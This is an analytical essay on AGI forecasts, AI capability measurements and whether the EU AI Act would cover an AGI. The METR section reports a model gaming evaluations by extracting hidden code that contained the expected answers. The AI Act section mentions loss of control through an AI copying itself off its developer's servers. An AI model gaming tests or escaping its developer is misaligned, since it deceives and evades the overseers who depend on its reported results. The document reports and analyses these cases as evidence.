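The scientists called von der Leyen's statement "unscientific and inaccurate", which are separate accusations. A claim is unscientific if the person making it lacks good evidence and inaccurate if it is wrong, so a forecast based on a coin toss would be unscientific even if it came true.

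The accusation of inaccuracy was premature, because the forecast was for 2026 and the scientists were writing in November 2025. They could reasonably have called the forecast unlikely, but they could not yet have known that it was wrong.

The accusation of poor support was much stronger. Von der Leyen gave a year, attached no probability to it and cited nobody. When the ICCL asked for the basis for her claim, the Commission offered four names and a general reference to the literature. A survey of researchers, or a published forecast with its method and margin of error, would have been far better. But the scientists overstated the evidence she needed. They contrasted the executives' statements with "empirical evidence and formal proof", and nobody can formally prove a forecast about technology, including one that AI would take until 2050.

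Another commissioner had a similar problem that autumn. In a speech on 25 September 2025, research commissioner Ekaterina Zaharieva said AI could raise patent filings in materials science by almost 40%. Science|Business, a news outlet on research policy, found that her likely source was a paper by a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that reported a 39% increase. The university had disowned the paper in May and said it had no confidence in the data. A Commission spokesperson did not deny that this was the source but pointed to an article in *Nature*, which does not mention AI's effect on patents.

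Zaharieva's likely source was an academic with no obvious commercial interest. A rule against trusting technology executives would not have caught the mistake, but looking up the paper would have. This suggests that the Commission's main failure was repeating claims without checking them, and that its sources' commercial motives were only part of the problem.

How much should those motives count? Walsh (2025), in *Politicians like experts, AI has visionaries, and that’s a problem*, writes that what industry figures tell politicians may or may not be true, but is always partial. This seems right, and a small calculation shows what follows from it. Suppose that, before hearing from any executive, someone gives the forecast a 20% chance of being true. Suppose also that an executive would make it with 95% probability if it were true and with 80% probability if it were false, because optimism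 attracts investors in both cases. After hearing the executive, the chance that the forecast is true becomes:

(0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.80) ≈ 0.23

The numbers are invented, but they show why a statement from someone with a stake in the forecast is weak evidence. The executive's statement raises the estimate only from 20% to 23%. The estimate still rises, though, so the motive is no reason to think the forecast false. Executives may also know things outsiders don't, since they see their companies' models first. The sensible response is to ask them for test results and have someone independent check them.

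The same applies to the ICCL. It campaigns against harms from AI and has its own reasons to dislike the forecast, but this does not make its criticism wrong.

### How to check the forecast at the end of 2026

Neither von der Leyen nor the spokesperson explained what would count as approaching human reasoning. Anyone who wanted to check the forecast would have to settle several things:

- whether the comparison is with an average adult or with an expert
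- whether the problems are short written ones or projects that take days
- how near to the human score is near enough
- whether the problems are new, since a model may have seen old ones in training
- who runs the test

These choices can decide the result because AI's abilities are uneven, as Negele and colleagues described. If the test is the Mathematical Olympiad, von der Leyen's date was too late, but AI still had a long way to go at running a vending machine business when she spoke.

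A fair test might give the same new problems to a model and a group of ordinary adults, with equal time and tools, in four fields such as mathematics, science, law and everyday planning. The forecast would count as true if the model scored at least 90% of the human average in every field. An overall average would be misleading. If people scored 60 in each field and the model scored 95, 90, 60 and 20, the model's average of 66 would be higher than the human average. But most people would not say that it reasons almost as well as a person, because it failed badly in one field.

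The best time to choose such a test was May 2025. As of October 2026, many results are public, so supporters and critics of the forecast can each pick a test whose results support their view.

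## How strong is the evidence that AGI could arrive soon?

AI improved very quickly in 2026 on tasks that a computer can mark. The main disagreement is about how far this progress carries over to work that a computer cannot mark. The evidence makes AGI before 2040 a serious possibility, but it does not support any particular year.

### The case made to European policy makers

The Commission President gave no method when she forecast in May 2025 that AI would approach human reasoning within a year. That December, Negele and colleagues described in detail how they had reviewed the evidence. They gathered about 300 papers, government reports and industry analyses between July and November 2025, and limited the core of the review to texts in English. Their review was narrative, meaning that they chose and weighed sources by judgement rather than combining them with a formula. They examined existing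 AGI forecasts, then considered whether a shortage of computing power, data or new algorithms might stop progress before AGI is reached.

The forecasts come mainly from two secondary summaries. One, by Benjamin Todd in 2025, covers five groups. Leaders of AI companies expected AGI within about two to five years. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave "high-level machine intelligence" a 25% chance by the early 2030s and a 50% chance by the 2040s. The forecasting group Samotsvety gave AGI about a 25% chance by the late 2020s. On Metaculus, the median forecast in 2020 was that AGI was about 50 years away, but by late 2024 the median date was 2031. Superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting events, gave substantially later dates, but they gave them in 2022, before some of the recent progress.

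The research institute Epoch AI produced the other summary in 2023. It concerns "transformative AI", meaning AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution. Epoch separated forecasts that come from an explicit mathematical model from those that rest on somebody's overall judgement, and gave each source a weight:

| Type of forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit model | 8% | 27% | 54% |
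| Overall judgement | 25% | 57% | 88% |

The forecasts based on judgement give three times the probability of AGI by 2030 that the other kind gives, and Negele and colleagues do not say which kind deserves more trust. The summaries by Todd and Epoch both include forecasts from Metaculus and Samotsvety, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they used separate sources.

Negele and colleagues then looked for limits. Developers were increasing the compute for their largest models about fivefold each year. Better algorithms also halved the compute needed for a given performance every eight months, a gain of about 2.8 times a year. Together, these increased "effective compute" about 14 times a year, close to the paper's figure of 15.

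By late 2024, developers had used most of the good text on the internet, so data looked like the nearest limit. They responded with more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and a program or another model checks the results. The developer then trains the model on the difference between good and bad attempts. This creates new training data for tasks where answers can be checked. Negele and colleagues doubt that the resulting skills always transfer, and give the example of an assistant that learns to file American taxes and then struggles with European ones.

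Electricity is the main limit on compute. AI data centres could need 68 gigawatts worldwide by 2027, slightly more than Poland's total generating capacity. Even so, experts whom Negele and colleagues cite were confident that developers would train a model with 10²⁹ FLOP before 2030, about a thousand times more than the largest model of 2025. At fivefold growth a year, this would take:

log(1,000) / log(5) ≈ 4.3 years

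Counting from the end of 2025, the trend reaches 10²⁹ FLOP in early 2030, and Negele and colleagues think that growth in compute may slow, so "before 2030" looks slightly optimistic. Even with a delay of two or three years, such a model would still arrive near the start of their window.

Algorithms are the hardest of the three to predict. Good ideas may be getting harder to find, or AI may start finding them itself. Negele and colleagues cite a theoretical study that gives a 40% chance that automated research could compress three years of progress into four months. They also cite interviews with eight leading AI researchers, who disagreed substantially about the timing and size of any such acceleration.

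Negele and colleagues conclude that none of the three inputs has a clear limit that would make AGI implausible soon. This is reasonable, but it shows only that the inputs can keep growing, not that a model with a thousand times more compute could handle the unwritten knowledge and long projects that the models of 2025 could not. Their view that AGI could arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier, therefore rests on judgement, and they give no probability for it. In their summary, they describe it as one plausible scenario and not a precise forecast. They also write there that AGI soon is "likely enough" to deserve attention, but the full chapter has "plausible enough", which fits the evidence better.

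### METR's task horizons

Negele and colleagues finished their research in November 2025, and one of their main measurements is now out of date. It comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) proposes measuring a model by the length of the tasks it can do. Kwa and colleagues timed skilled people on a set of tasks and gave the same tasks to models. A model's "50% time horizon" is how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, however quickly the model itself works.

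METR put the horizon of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at 3.5 minutes. In March 2026 it tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and found a horizon of at least 16 hours. That is about eight doublings in three years, or one every four and a half months.

Negele and colleagues used METR's earlier estimate of one doubling every seven months, and calculated that AI would manage month-long software tasks half the time by 2031. A working month is about 167 hours, so starting from 16 hours requires:

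log₂(167 / 16) ≈ 3.4 doublings

At four months per doubling, this takes about 14 months and puts the milestone in May 2027, roughly four years earlier than they expected.

This projection is fragile because METR's tasks had become too easy. METR (2026) had raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the larger set as nearly saturated. Once a model solves almost every task, the test can show that the model's time horizon is long but not how long. METR has said that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set. The record also has gaps, because METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, leaves out some models.

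Cheating is another problem. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do, but the model might have completed some of those tasks without cheating, so counting them as failures may understate its ability.

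These tasks are mostly software and reasoning problems with clear instructions and a definite result, so even a perfect measurement of them would leave out a lot. In a post about the original research, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR observed that models with impressive scores could not reliably do the work of a remote executive assistant, and called the link between its measure and real-world impact unclear.

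*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents a new set of tests that METR published on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially. But models did worse when the work required judgement. METR asked them to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

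This result is the most informative for the RAND Europe definition of AGI, because a lot of paid cognitive work consists of deciding what is worth doing. But it comes from only a couple of tasks, and most human professionals probably could not design a useful test for METR either.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the two scores of GPT-6 Astra

Unlike METR's tasks, ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently a model learns to solve abstract puzzles in unfamiliar environments. This addresses an old complaint about AI tests, that a model may have seen similar questions in training. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, no frontier model scored above 1%.

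Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that in September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with one setup and 62.7% with another. The difference comes from the harness, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions. Astra got the higher score with a "Provider Adapter" harness, which has features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view as it works, and the lower score with the standard harness used for every company's models.

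Both scores are valid. The 62.7% score is better for comparing Astra with a rival, while the 99.9% score shows what OpenAI's whole system can do in these puzzles, which matters because customers also use a model together with software built around it. Even the lower score is a very large improvement in six months.

Neither score shows that Astra is AGI, and ARC Prize does not claim otherwise. The test environments are closed and deterministic, so the same action always has the same effect. In an office, by contrast, colleagues change their minds, instructions contradict each other, and there is often no clear signal that a task is complete.

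Broader tests show that progress remains uneven. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capabilities index, on which Astra scored 166, the highest of any model at the time. But Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* shows that Astra scored 170 in mathematics and only 164 in software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) tested models in 11 fields, including law, finance, biology and chip design, and the best model scored 12%. However, the test was designed to be very difficult, and a low score is weak evidence about AGI without knowing how well human professionals would do.

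### Is AI speeding up its own development?

Negele and colleagues treated faster progress through automated AI research as a possibility with little direct evidence. METR has since looked for evidence of this at Anthropic, a leading AI company. METR's researchers worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to data on unreleased models and interviews with staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

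METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate draws on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Scores on that index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup.

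It guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the extra speed. The old rate counts as 1, so the pace with only AI's contribution added would be:

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7

The result is sensitive to both inputs. The 80% figure is a guess. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that METR's estimate of the total speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how difficult the test questions were. At the bottom of that range, AI would have sped up progress by only 8%, and at the top it would have made progress about 2.5 times as fast.

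METR also pointed out that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers easily checked tasks, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the newest model made them around 12 times as productive. METR rightly treated this as very weak evidence, since a company whose staff were all 12 times as productive would presumably have improved its models by more than a factor of two.

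The case for a lasting acceleration also depends on models that Anthropic has not released. Zvi, a commentator who expects rapid progress, accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change in the pace of progress.

Outsiders cannot check most of that case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help its competitors. This may well be true, but readers have to trust METR's judgement on the parts that matter most.

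### The forecasts side by side

The study at Anthropic changed several forecasts within days, including those of the AI Futures Project, a group that regularly forecasts AI progress and had expected the main milestones later. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave mid-2028 as Kokotajlo's median date for an "Automated Coder". It defined this as AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher", AI that the company would give up even its best human researchers to keep, would probably arrive in 2027.

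Some people who take AGI seriously disagreed. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi put the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at not far below 50%, and worried that some people were overreacting. In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gave much later dates for when AI would outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

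| Forecast, and when | What has to exist | Date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negele and colleagues, December 2025 | AI that can do most economically useful cognitive work | 2030 to 2040, or earlier | None, but no probability given |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) | None stated with the date |
| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | AI better than top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters (medians) | AGI arrives before 2100 |
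| Metaculus, July 2026 | A general AI system, including robotics | October 2032 | None |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Zvi, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Under 50% in 2027 | None |

The institute's experts gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100, and their median of 2050 applies only if it does. Their overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore roughly 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, so quoting 2050 as the date by which they think AGI is more likely than not overstates their confidence. The condition in the AI Futures forecast also makes its date earlier than an unconditional forecast would be, because governments or companies might well cause a slowdown. The chief executive of Anthropic has publicly called for one.

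Metaculus's median forecast for AGI moved from 2031 in late 2024 to late 2032 by July 2026, even though AI improved enormously in the meantime. The question's robotics requirement may explain this, since a model can become much better at mathematics without getting any better at handling objects.

None of the forecasters in the table can yet have a track record on AGI. They do have records on shorter-term questions, and several of their recent errors were underestimates of progress. The AI Futures Project called the acceleration at Anthropic very unexpected, and Negele and colleagues note that progress had repeatedly surprised the AI researchers in Todd's summary. This is a reason to move somewhat towards earlier dates, but surprise at how fast AI learns to code is weaker evidence of how fast it will learn everything else.

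### Benchmarks and real work

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the best-documented sceptical argument. He compares the length of tasks that AI can complete on benchmarks with the length it can complete in real work, using figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. Naam estimates that, at an 80% success rate, AI could handle real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for faulty tools and impossible requests. The task lengths implied by benchmarks are 41 times longer than Google's real figure and 33 times longer than OpenAI's. He also finds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's real figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts.

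Part of this gap comes from timing different people. METR timed skilled programmers who were new to a task, and Naam notes that an expert familiar with the work might be up to ten times faster. If familiarity accounts for a full factor of ten, the remaining gap at OpenAI is only about a factor of three. Researchers may also give AI harder and vaguer work as it improves, which would hold down its success rate even as its abilities grow.

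The more important reply is that exponential growth closes even large gaps quickly. A factor of 33 is about five doublings:

- at one doubling every four months, real work catches up with today's benchmark level in about 20 months
- at one doubling a year, it takes five years

The current size of the gap matters less than how fast AI improves at real work. Naam has evidence of slow growth at one company, which is the right thing to measure, but four months of data is too little to be conclusive. Data from several companies over a longer period would be more useful than another benchmark.

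### Reliability

An assistant that succeeds half the time is often useless. By METR's figures, Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours at 50% success but, as Naam reports, only about 4 hours at 80%. Errors also accumulate over long projects. An AI that gets each stage right 80% of the time would complete a ten-stage project correctly about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰).

This calculation assumes that nobody notices the errors. When a computer can check each result, an AI can try again after a failure. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success, three independent attempts will produce at least one success 87.5% of the time, and the checker can identify it. In practice, the attempts may all fail for the same reason, so the true figure is lower. Even so, automatic checking makes an unreliable AI very useful for code or mathematics. Such checking helps far less with a legal strategy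 or a hiring decision, where a bad answer may look good for months.

### Can language models get there?

Some sceptics think current methods will stop yielding progress before they produce AGI, a possibility the *International AI Safety Report* also raises. Reinforcement learning works best where success is easy to check. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who was about to join the University of California, Berkeley, told reporters he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America.

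One reply is that developers are already working on new approaches. Negele and colleagues mention models that keep learning from use after release, and simulated worlds in which AI could practise physical tasks. These might not work, but developers have already found a way around much of the "data wall", a shortage of text that many people thought would slow AI down.

Language models have also gone further than many critics expected. In late November 2026, Zvi wrote in *AI #196* that the mathematician Levent Alpoge and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He reported that Anthropic had cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. If the proof holds up, it would be very hard to argue that such models only repeat what they have read.

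But a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis would also be an extreme example of checkable work. A model could produce one and still be bad at choosing which research to fund. The sceptics' case is therefore strongest for work where feedback is slow or disputed. They most need evidence that models are improving slowly at such work, as well as evidence that they are behind.

### Who gains from an early date

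Companies that sell AI benefit when investors believe that AGI is close. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman suggested that people might one day look back on it as the moment AGI arrived. METR studied Anthropic as the company prepared to go public, which it did in November, according to Zvi in *AI #195*.

These interests can also affect independent testers. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes critics who doubt that METR can act as a check on Anthropic while it depends on the company for access. METR also needed OpenAI to review and approve its post on GPT-5.6 Sol before publishing it.

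Yet the companies also publish evidence that makes AI look weaker. Naam's entire comparison relies on data from OpenAI and Google. OpenAI's own figure was even lower than Naam's adjusted estimate of 16 minutes. It deserves extra weight because a company that only wanted to excite investors would be unlikely to publish it. Because METR's evidence was removed, the conclusion deserves less weight than it would if readers could see the data, but the missing data wouldn't necessarily contradict it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and is very worried about rapid progress, also asked for much more concrete evidence.

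### Same trend, different date

The last objection is that AGI is too vague to forecast. A hypothetical example shows how much vagueness can harm a forecast. Anna and Boris agree that in 2026 AI can do 20% of paid cognitive tasks as well as a person, and that the share it cannot do halves every five years.

| Year | Tasks AI cannot do | Tasks AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 80% | 20% |
| 2031 | 40% | 60% |
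| 2036 | 20% | 80% |
| 2041 | 10% | 90% |
| 2046 | 5% | 95% |
| 2051 | 2.5% | 97.5% |

Anna defines AGI as AI that can do most cognitive work, and sets the bar at 60%. Boris requires almost all of it and sets the bar at 97.5%. Anna therefore expects AGI in 2031 and Boris expects it in 2051, although they agree about what AI will be able to do in every single year. The gap between their dates is:

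5 × log₂(40 / 2.5) = 20 years

This formula does not include the figure for 2026, so Anna and Boris would stay 20 years apart even if they both underestimated today's AI. The gap depends heavily on the halving time. If the remaining share halved every year, their dates would be only four years apart. Definitions therefore matter most when progress is slow, and someone who expects AI to speed up progress by automating its own research has less reason to worry about them. If the last few tasks are much harder than the rest, the gap grows beyond 20 years.

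Forecasters have responded to the vagueness by choosing narrower milestones, such as the Automated Coder. This helps because a company could at least ask whether it would rather lose its engineers or its AI. But the milestone is still hard to connect to anything measurable. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead acknowledged that they did not know which METR time horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would. They now prefer to extrapolate from how much AI speeds up programmers. An Automated Coder would also fall well short of AGI under either of the definitions Anna and Boris use, since most cognitive work is not programming.

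## Would the AI Act apply to an AGI?

The AI Act would apply to an AGI that a company sold in Europe, and would almost certainly put it under the strictest rules for general-purpose models. It would do much less to regulate an AGI that a company keeps for its own use or that a government builds for its army.

The Digital Omnibus amendments of July 2026 did not change the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model, its rules on systemic risk in Articles 51 and 52, or the criteria in Annex XIII. They changed Article 2, which sets the Act's scope, only for high-risk products and personal data.

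### Is an AGI a general-purpose AI model?

An AI that could do most cognitive work as well as people would easily meet the first two conditions in Article 3(63), "significant generality" and competence at a wide range of distinct tasks. The third condition is that others can build the model into a variety of products. This concerns what is technically possible, so a developer could not avoid the condition by forbidding such use in a contract and offering its AGI only through its own app.

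The Commission's rule of thumb could miss an unusual AGI, such as one that only moved a cursor or a robot arm. But the rule is only a presumption, so such an AGI would still count as general-purpose.

The word "model" causes more trouble. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) points out that the Act defines an AI system but not an AI model. Roughly, the model is what the developer trains, and the system is the finished product, which may combine several models with an interface, a memory and other tools. A system might be an AGI even if no single model in it is. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed that the software around a model can greatly affect its performance, so a future model might match humans with one set of tools and fall well short with another.

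The distinction between an AGI and the model inside it makes little difference to the first step of the legal test. The requirements for a general-purpose model are so low that the model inside an AGI would almost certainly meet them, even if the model alone were not an AGI. The distinction matters more for systemic risk.

### High-impact capabilities and systemic risk

Article 3(64), as reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 3*, defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". This compares a model with other models, so nobody has to decide whether it equals a human. The first AGI on the market would easily meet the definition, because there would be no better model to compare it with.

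An AGI released after the first one might not count as having high-impact capabilities under the AI Act. The European Commission expects the threshold to rise as AI improves, and it checks whether a model is among the most advanced at the time its developer reports it. If one company released the first AGI in 2032 and another released an equally capable model in 2036, when the best models were far ahead, the second company could argue that its AGI did not have high-impact capabilities. Society may have better defences by then, but the second model could still do the things that made the first one worrying.

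Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must be specific to these high-impact capabilities. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model is widely used or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on matters such as public health, security or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale "across the value chain", the series of companies between a model's developer and its users.

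It is unclear whether loss of control over an AGI would qualify as a systemic risk under the AI Act. The effects on public security would be serious enough, but the Act defines systemic risks as ones that can spread at scale across the value chain, and an AI that copied itself off its developer's servers would not need a value chain to spread. Someone who considers loss of control science fiction could also deny that it is reasonably foreseeable.

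Much of the answer is in Recital 110, the part of the Act that comes closest to the debate about AGI. It lists kinds of systemic risk that deserve attention, including unintended problems of control that arise when a model is not aligned with human intent, and models that copy themselves or train other models. Recitals create no duties of their own, but courts use them to interpret the articles, and this one makes it hard to argue that lawmakers had only ordinary product faults in mind.

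### The compute threshold

Measuring capabilities is difficult, so lawmakers added a shortcut. Under Article 51(2), which the European Commission's *Article 51* gives as it stood on 27 July 2026, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. For a model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens, the standard approximation gives:

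6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The model exceeds the threshold almost four times over, so the law presumes that it carries systemic risk. Now take a hypothetical, more efficient model with 30 billion parameters and 40 trillion tokens:

6 × (30 × 10⁹) × (40 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The model's training compute is 28% below the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, so the presumption of high-impact capabilities does not apply, even if the model proves to be an AGI. Its developer would have to train it on about 56 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

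The second estimate may be too low, though. Recital 111 counts all the computation that goes into improving a model before release, including fine-tuning and the production of synthetic data, which is training material that another AI generates. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token. If the larger model above had written 4 trillion of the 40 trillion tokens, that alone would have taken:

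2 × (405 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The total would then be about 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just over the threshold. Developers often make small models capable by training them on the output of large ones, so the law covers more small, efficient models than the simple formula suggests.

It would still miss a model that was efficient because of better algorithms. If compute needs keep halving every eight months, the rate Negele and colleagues report, a developer could match the 405-billion-parameter model with less than 10²⁵ FLOP after:

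8 × log₂(3.8) ≈ 15 months

A compute threshold can miss a capable model that was trained efficiently. This is usually harmless, since the best models will have improved in the meantime, but it becomes a problem if the efficient model is the most capable in the world. According to a recital reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk, and compute would be a poor predictor for such a model.

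However, Article 51(1)(a) classifies any general-purpose model with high-impact capabilities as carrying systemic risk, without mentioning compute. On a literal reading, the 30-billion-parameter AGI would fall under the stricter rules as soon as its abilities matched those of the most advanced models. But the same provision requires those abilities to be judged using "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", and the Commission had not specified any when it published its guidelines. The Commission took the view in the guidelines that, until it does, a company has to report a model only if it crosses the compute threshold or is a large enough modification of a model that already has high-impact capabilities. The developer of the efficient AGI could therefore leave it unreported, and in practice the stricter rules would start only when the Commission acted.

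### Designation by the Commission

The Commission can designate a model as carrying systemic risk regardless of its training compute. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The criteria, listed in Annex XIII, include the model's size, training data, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and number of users. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once it is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

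A small but very capable AGI would be an obvious candidate for designation because of its benchmark results and autonomy. The Commission could designate it before many people used it, because no single criterion is mandatory.

The weakness of designating a model in this way is that the developer has no extra duties until it learns of the Commission's decision. By contrast, a company that crosses the compute threshold without reporting it has those duties as soon as it crosses, and risks a fine. The developer of an efficient AGI could therefore lawfully sell it without the systemic risk duties until the Commission had noticed the model, tested it and reached a decision. If the AGI is dangerous, the months this takes could be when the duties matter most.

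The problem is worse if the AGI is released openly. The European Commission says that developers who publish a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from most of the documentation duties, unless the model carries systemic risk. Until an open 30-billion-parameter AGI was designated as a systemic-risk model, its developer would have to do little under these rules beyond adopting a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data. Designation would end the exemption, but by then anyone could have downloaded the model.

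### The Joint Research Centre's studies

Designation depends on having a good way to measure capabilities. In October 2025 the Joint Research Centre published six studies on how to classify models, covering compute thresholds, generality, modified models, high-impact capabilities, safety benchmarks and reach. The studies give the opinions of fifteen outside experts who worked on these questions between September 2024 and June 2025. The Commission has not adopted those opinions as its own.

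The study by Burden and colleagues concerns the lower boundary, where an ordinary model becomes a general-purpose one. They start from research on human intelligence and list 14 cognitive abilities, which they reduce to four domains to spare developers work:

- attention and search
- comprehension and expression
- learning and abstraction
- quantitative and logical reasoning

The method rates each test question by how much of an ability it demands, so a model's results show how difficult a question it can handle. It then compares the results with human performance and combines the four domains into one measure of generality.

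The way of combining them matters a great deal for uneven AI. Suppose a model scores 0.9 in three domains and 0.1 in the fourth, and the pass mark is 0.5. Burden and colleagues consider three kinds of average:

| Average | Result | Pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.70 | Yes |
| Geometric | 0.52 | Barely |
| Harmonic | 0.30 | No |

The harmonic mean gives the most weight to a single weakness, much as the strict definition of AGI does. Burden and colleagues do not choose between the averages or set a pass mark. They argue that these choices depend on context and need regular revision. They aimed for a method that would stay relevant for about two years.

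This is probably the nearest thing to an AGI test that an EU institution has published, because it measures general ability and compares it with that of people. But it is meant only to separate a competent general model from a narrow one, and many models on sale in 2025 would presumably have counted as general. The separate study on high-impact capabilities addresses the boundary that would matter for an AGI.

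The Commission seems to have been in no hurry to turn this work into rules. In February 2026, *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported on an internal document listing the Commission's priorities for the year. The Commission gave low priority to the criteria for designating a model as having systemic risk, and put procedural rules for general-purpose models ahead of them.

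The Commission can still designate a model under Annex XIII as it stands. But the annex sets no thresholds for benchmarks or autonomy, so the first company to face designation could dispute how the Commission had weighed them. Lawmakers could have made the annex more precise in the July amendments but did not. The consolidated text of Article 51 from the same month still contains only one figure, 10²⁵ FLOP.

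Delay was reasonable if every important model was well above the compute threshold, but it would look much worse if a very capable model appeared below the threshold.

### Notification before training

The Commission should hear about a large model much earlier. *Article 52* gives a company two weeks to report a model after the threshold is met "or it becomes known that it will be met". Companies reserve their processors long before a training run, so under the Commission's guidelines they should estimate the total training compute before the main run starts. If the estimate is above 10²⁵ FLOP, the two weeks begin then.

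The Commission could therefore learn of a future AGI before its developer had trained it, but the required information would not show whether the model will be an AGI or another chatbot. The notification has to give the estimated compute to two significant figures and explain how the company arrived at it. For the first model above, the company would report 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and describe its calculation.

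A company that contests the classification must show that its model is an exception and does not present systemic risk. This requires it to disclose more information, which the European Commission expects to include benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is not finished. The stricter duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the company's arguments. Even after accepting them, the Commission can reverse its decision if the facts change or it finds that the company gave it misleading information.

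The Commission will not accept the argument that a model is harmless because of its safeguards. In its view, safeguards reduce a risk that still exists, and they count towards the company's duty to reduce it. A developer might argue that its AGI is safe because it is aligned with human wishes, and that alignment is one of the model's "specific characteristics", which Article 52 allows developers to cite. But developers produce alignment through training methods chosen for that purpose, so the Commission would probably treat it as a safeguard too.

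### An AGI that its developer keeps to itself

The duties for general-purpose models fall on a "provider". Under Article 3, a company becomes a provider by placing a model on the market, which means supplying it for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity. A company that uses an AGI only for its own research does not supply it to anyone. The first AGI could easily be used this way, since Negele and colleagues think AI might take over AI research before other cognitive work, and the developer might prefer to keep the advantage to itself for a while.

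The European Commission takes the contrary view. Its examples of placing a model on the market include using it for "internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to third parties" and internal uses that affect people's rights in the EU. If an AGI designed the next model that a company sold to Europeans, it would be essential to that product. Recital 97 supports this reading, since it exempts purely internal uses only when they are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights. Under the recital, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations.

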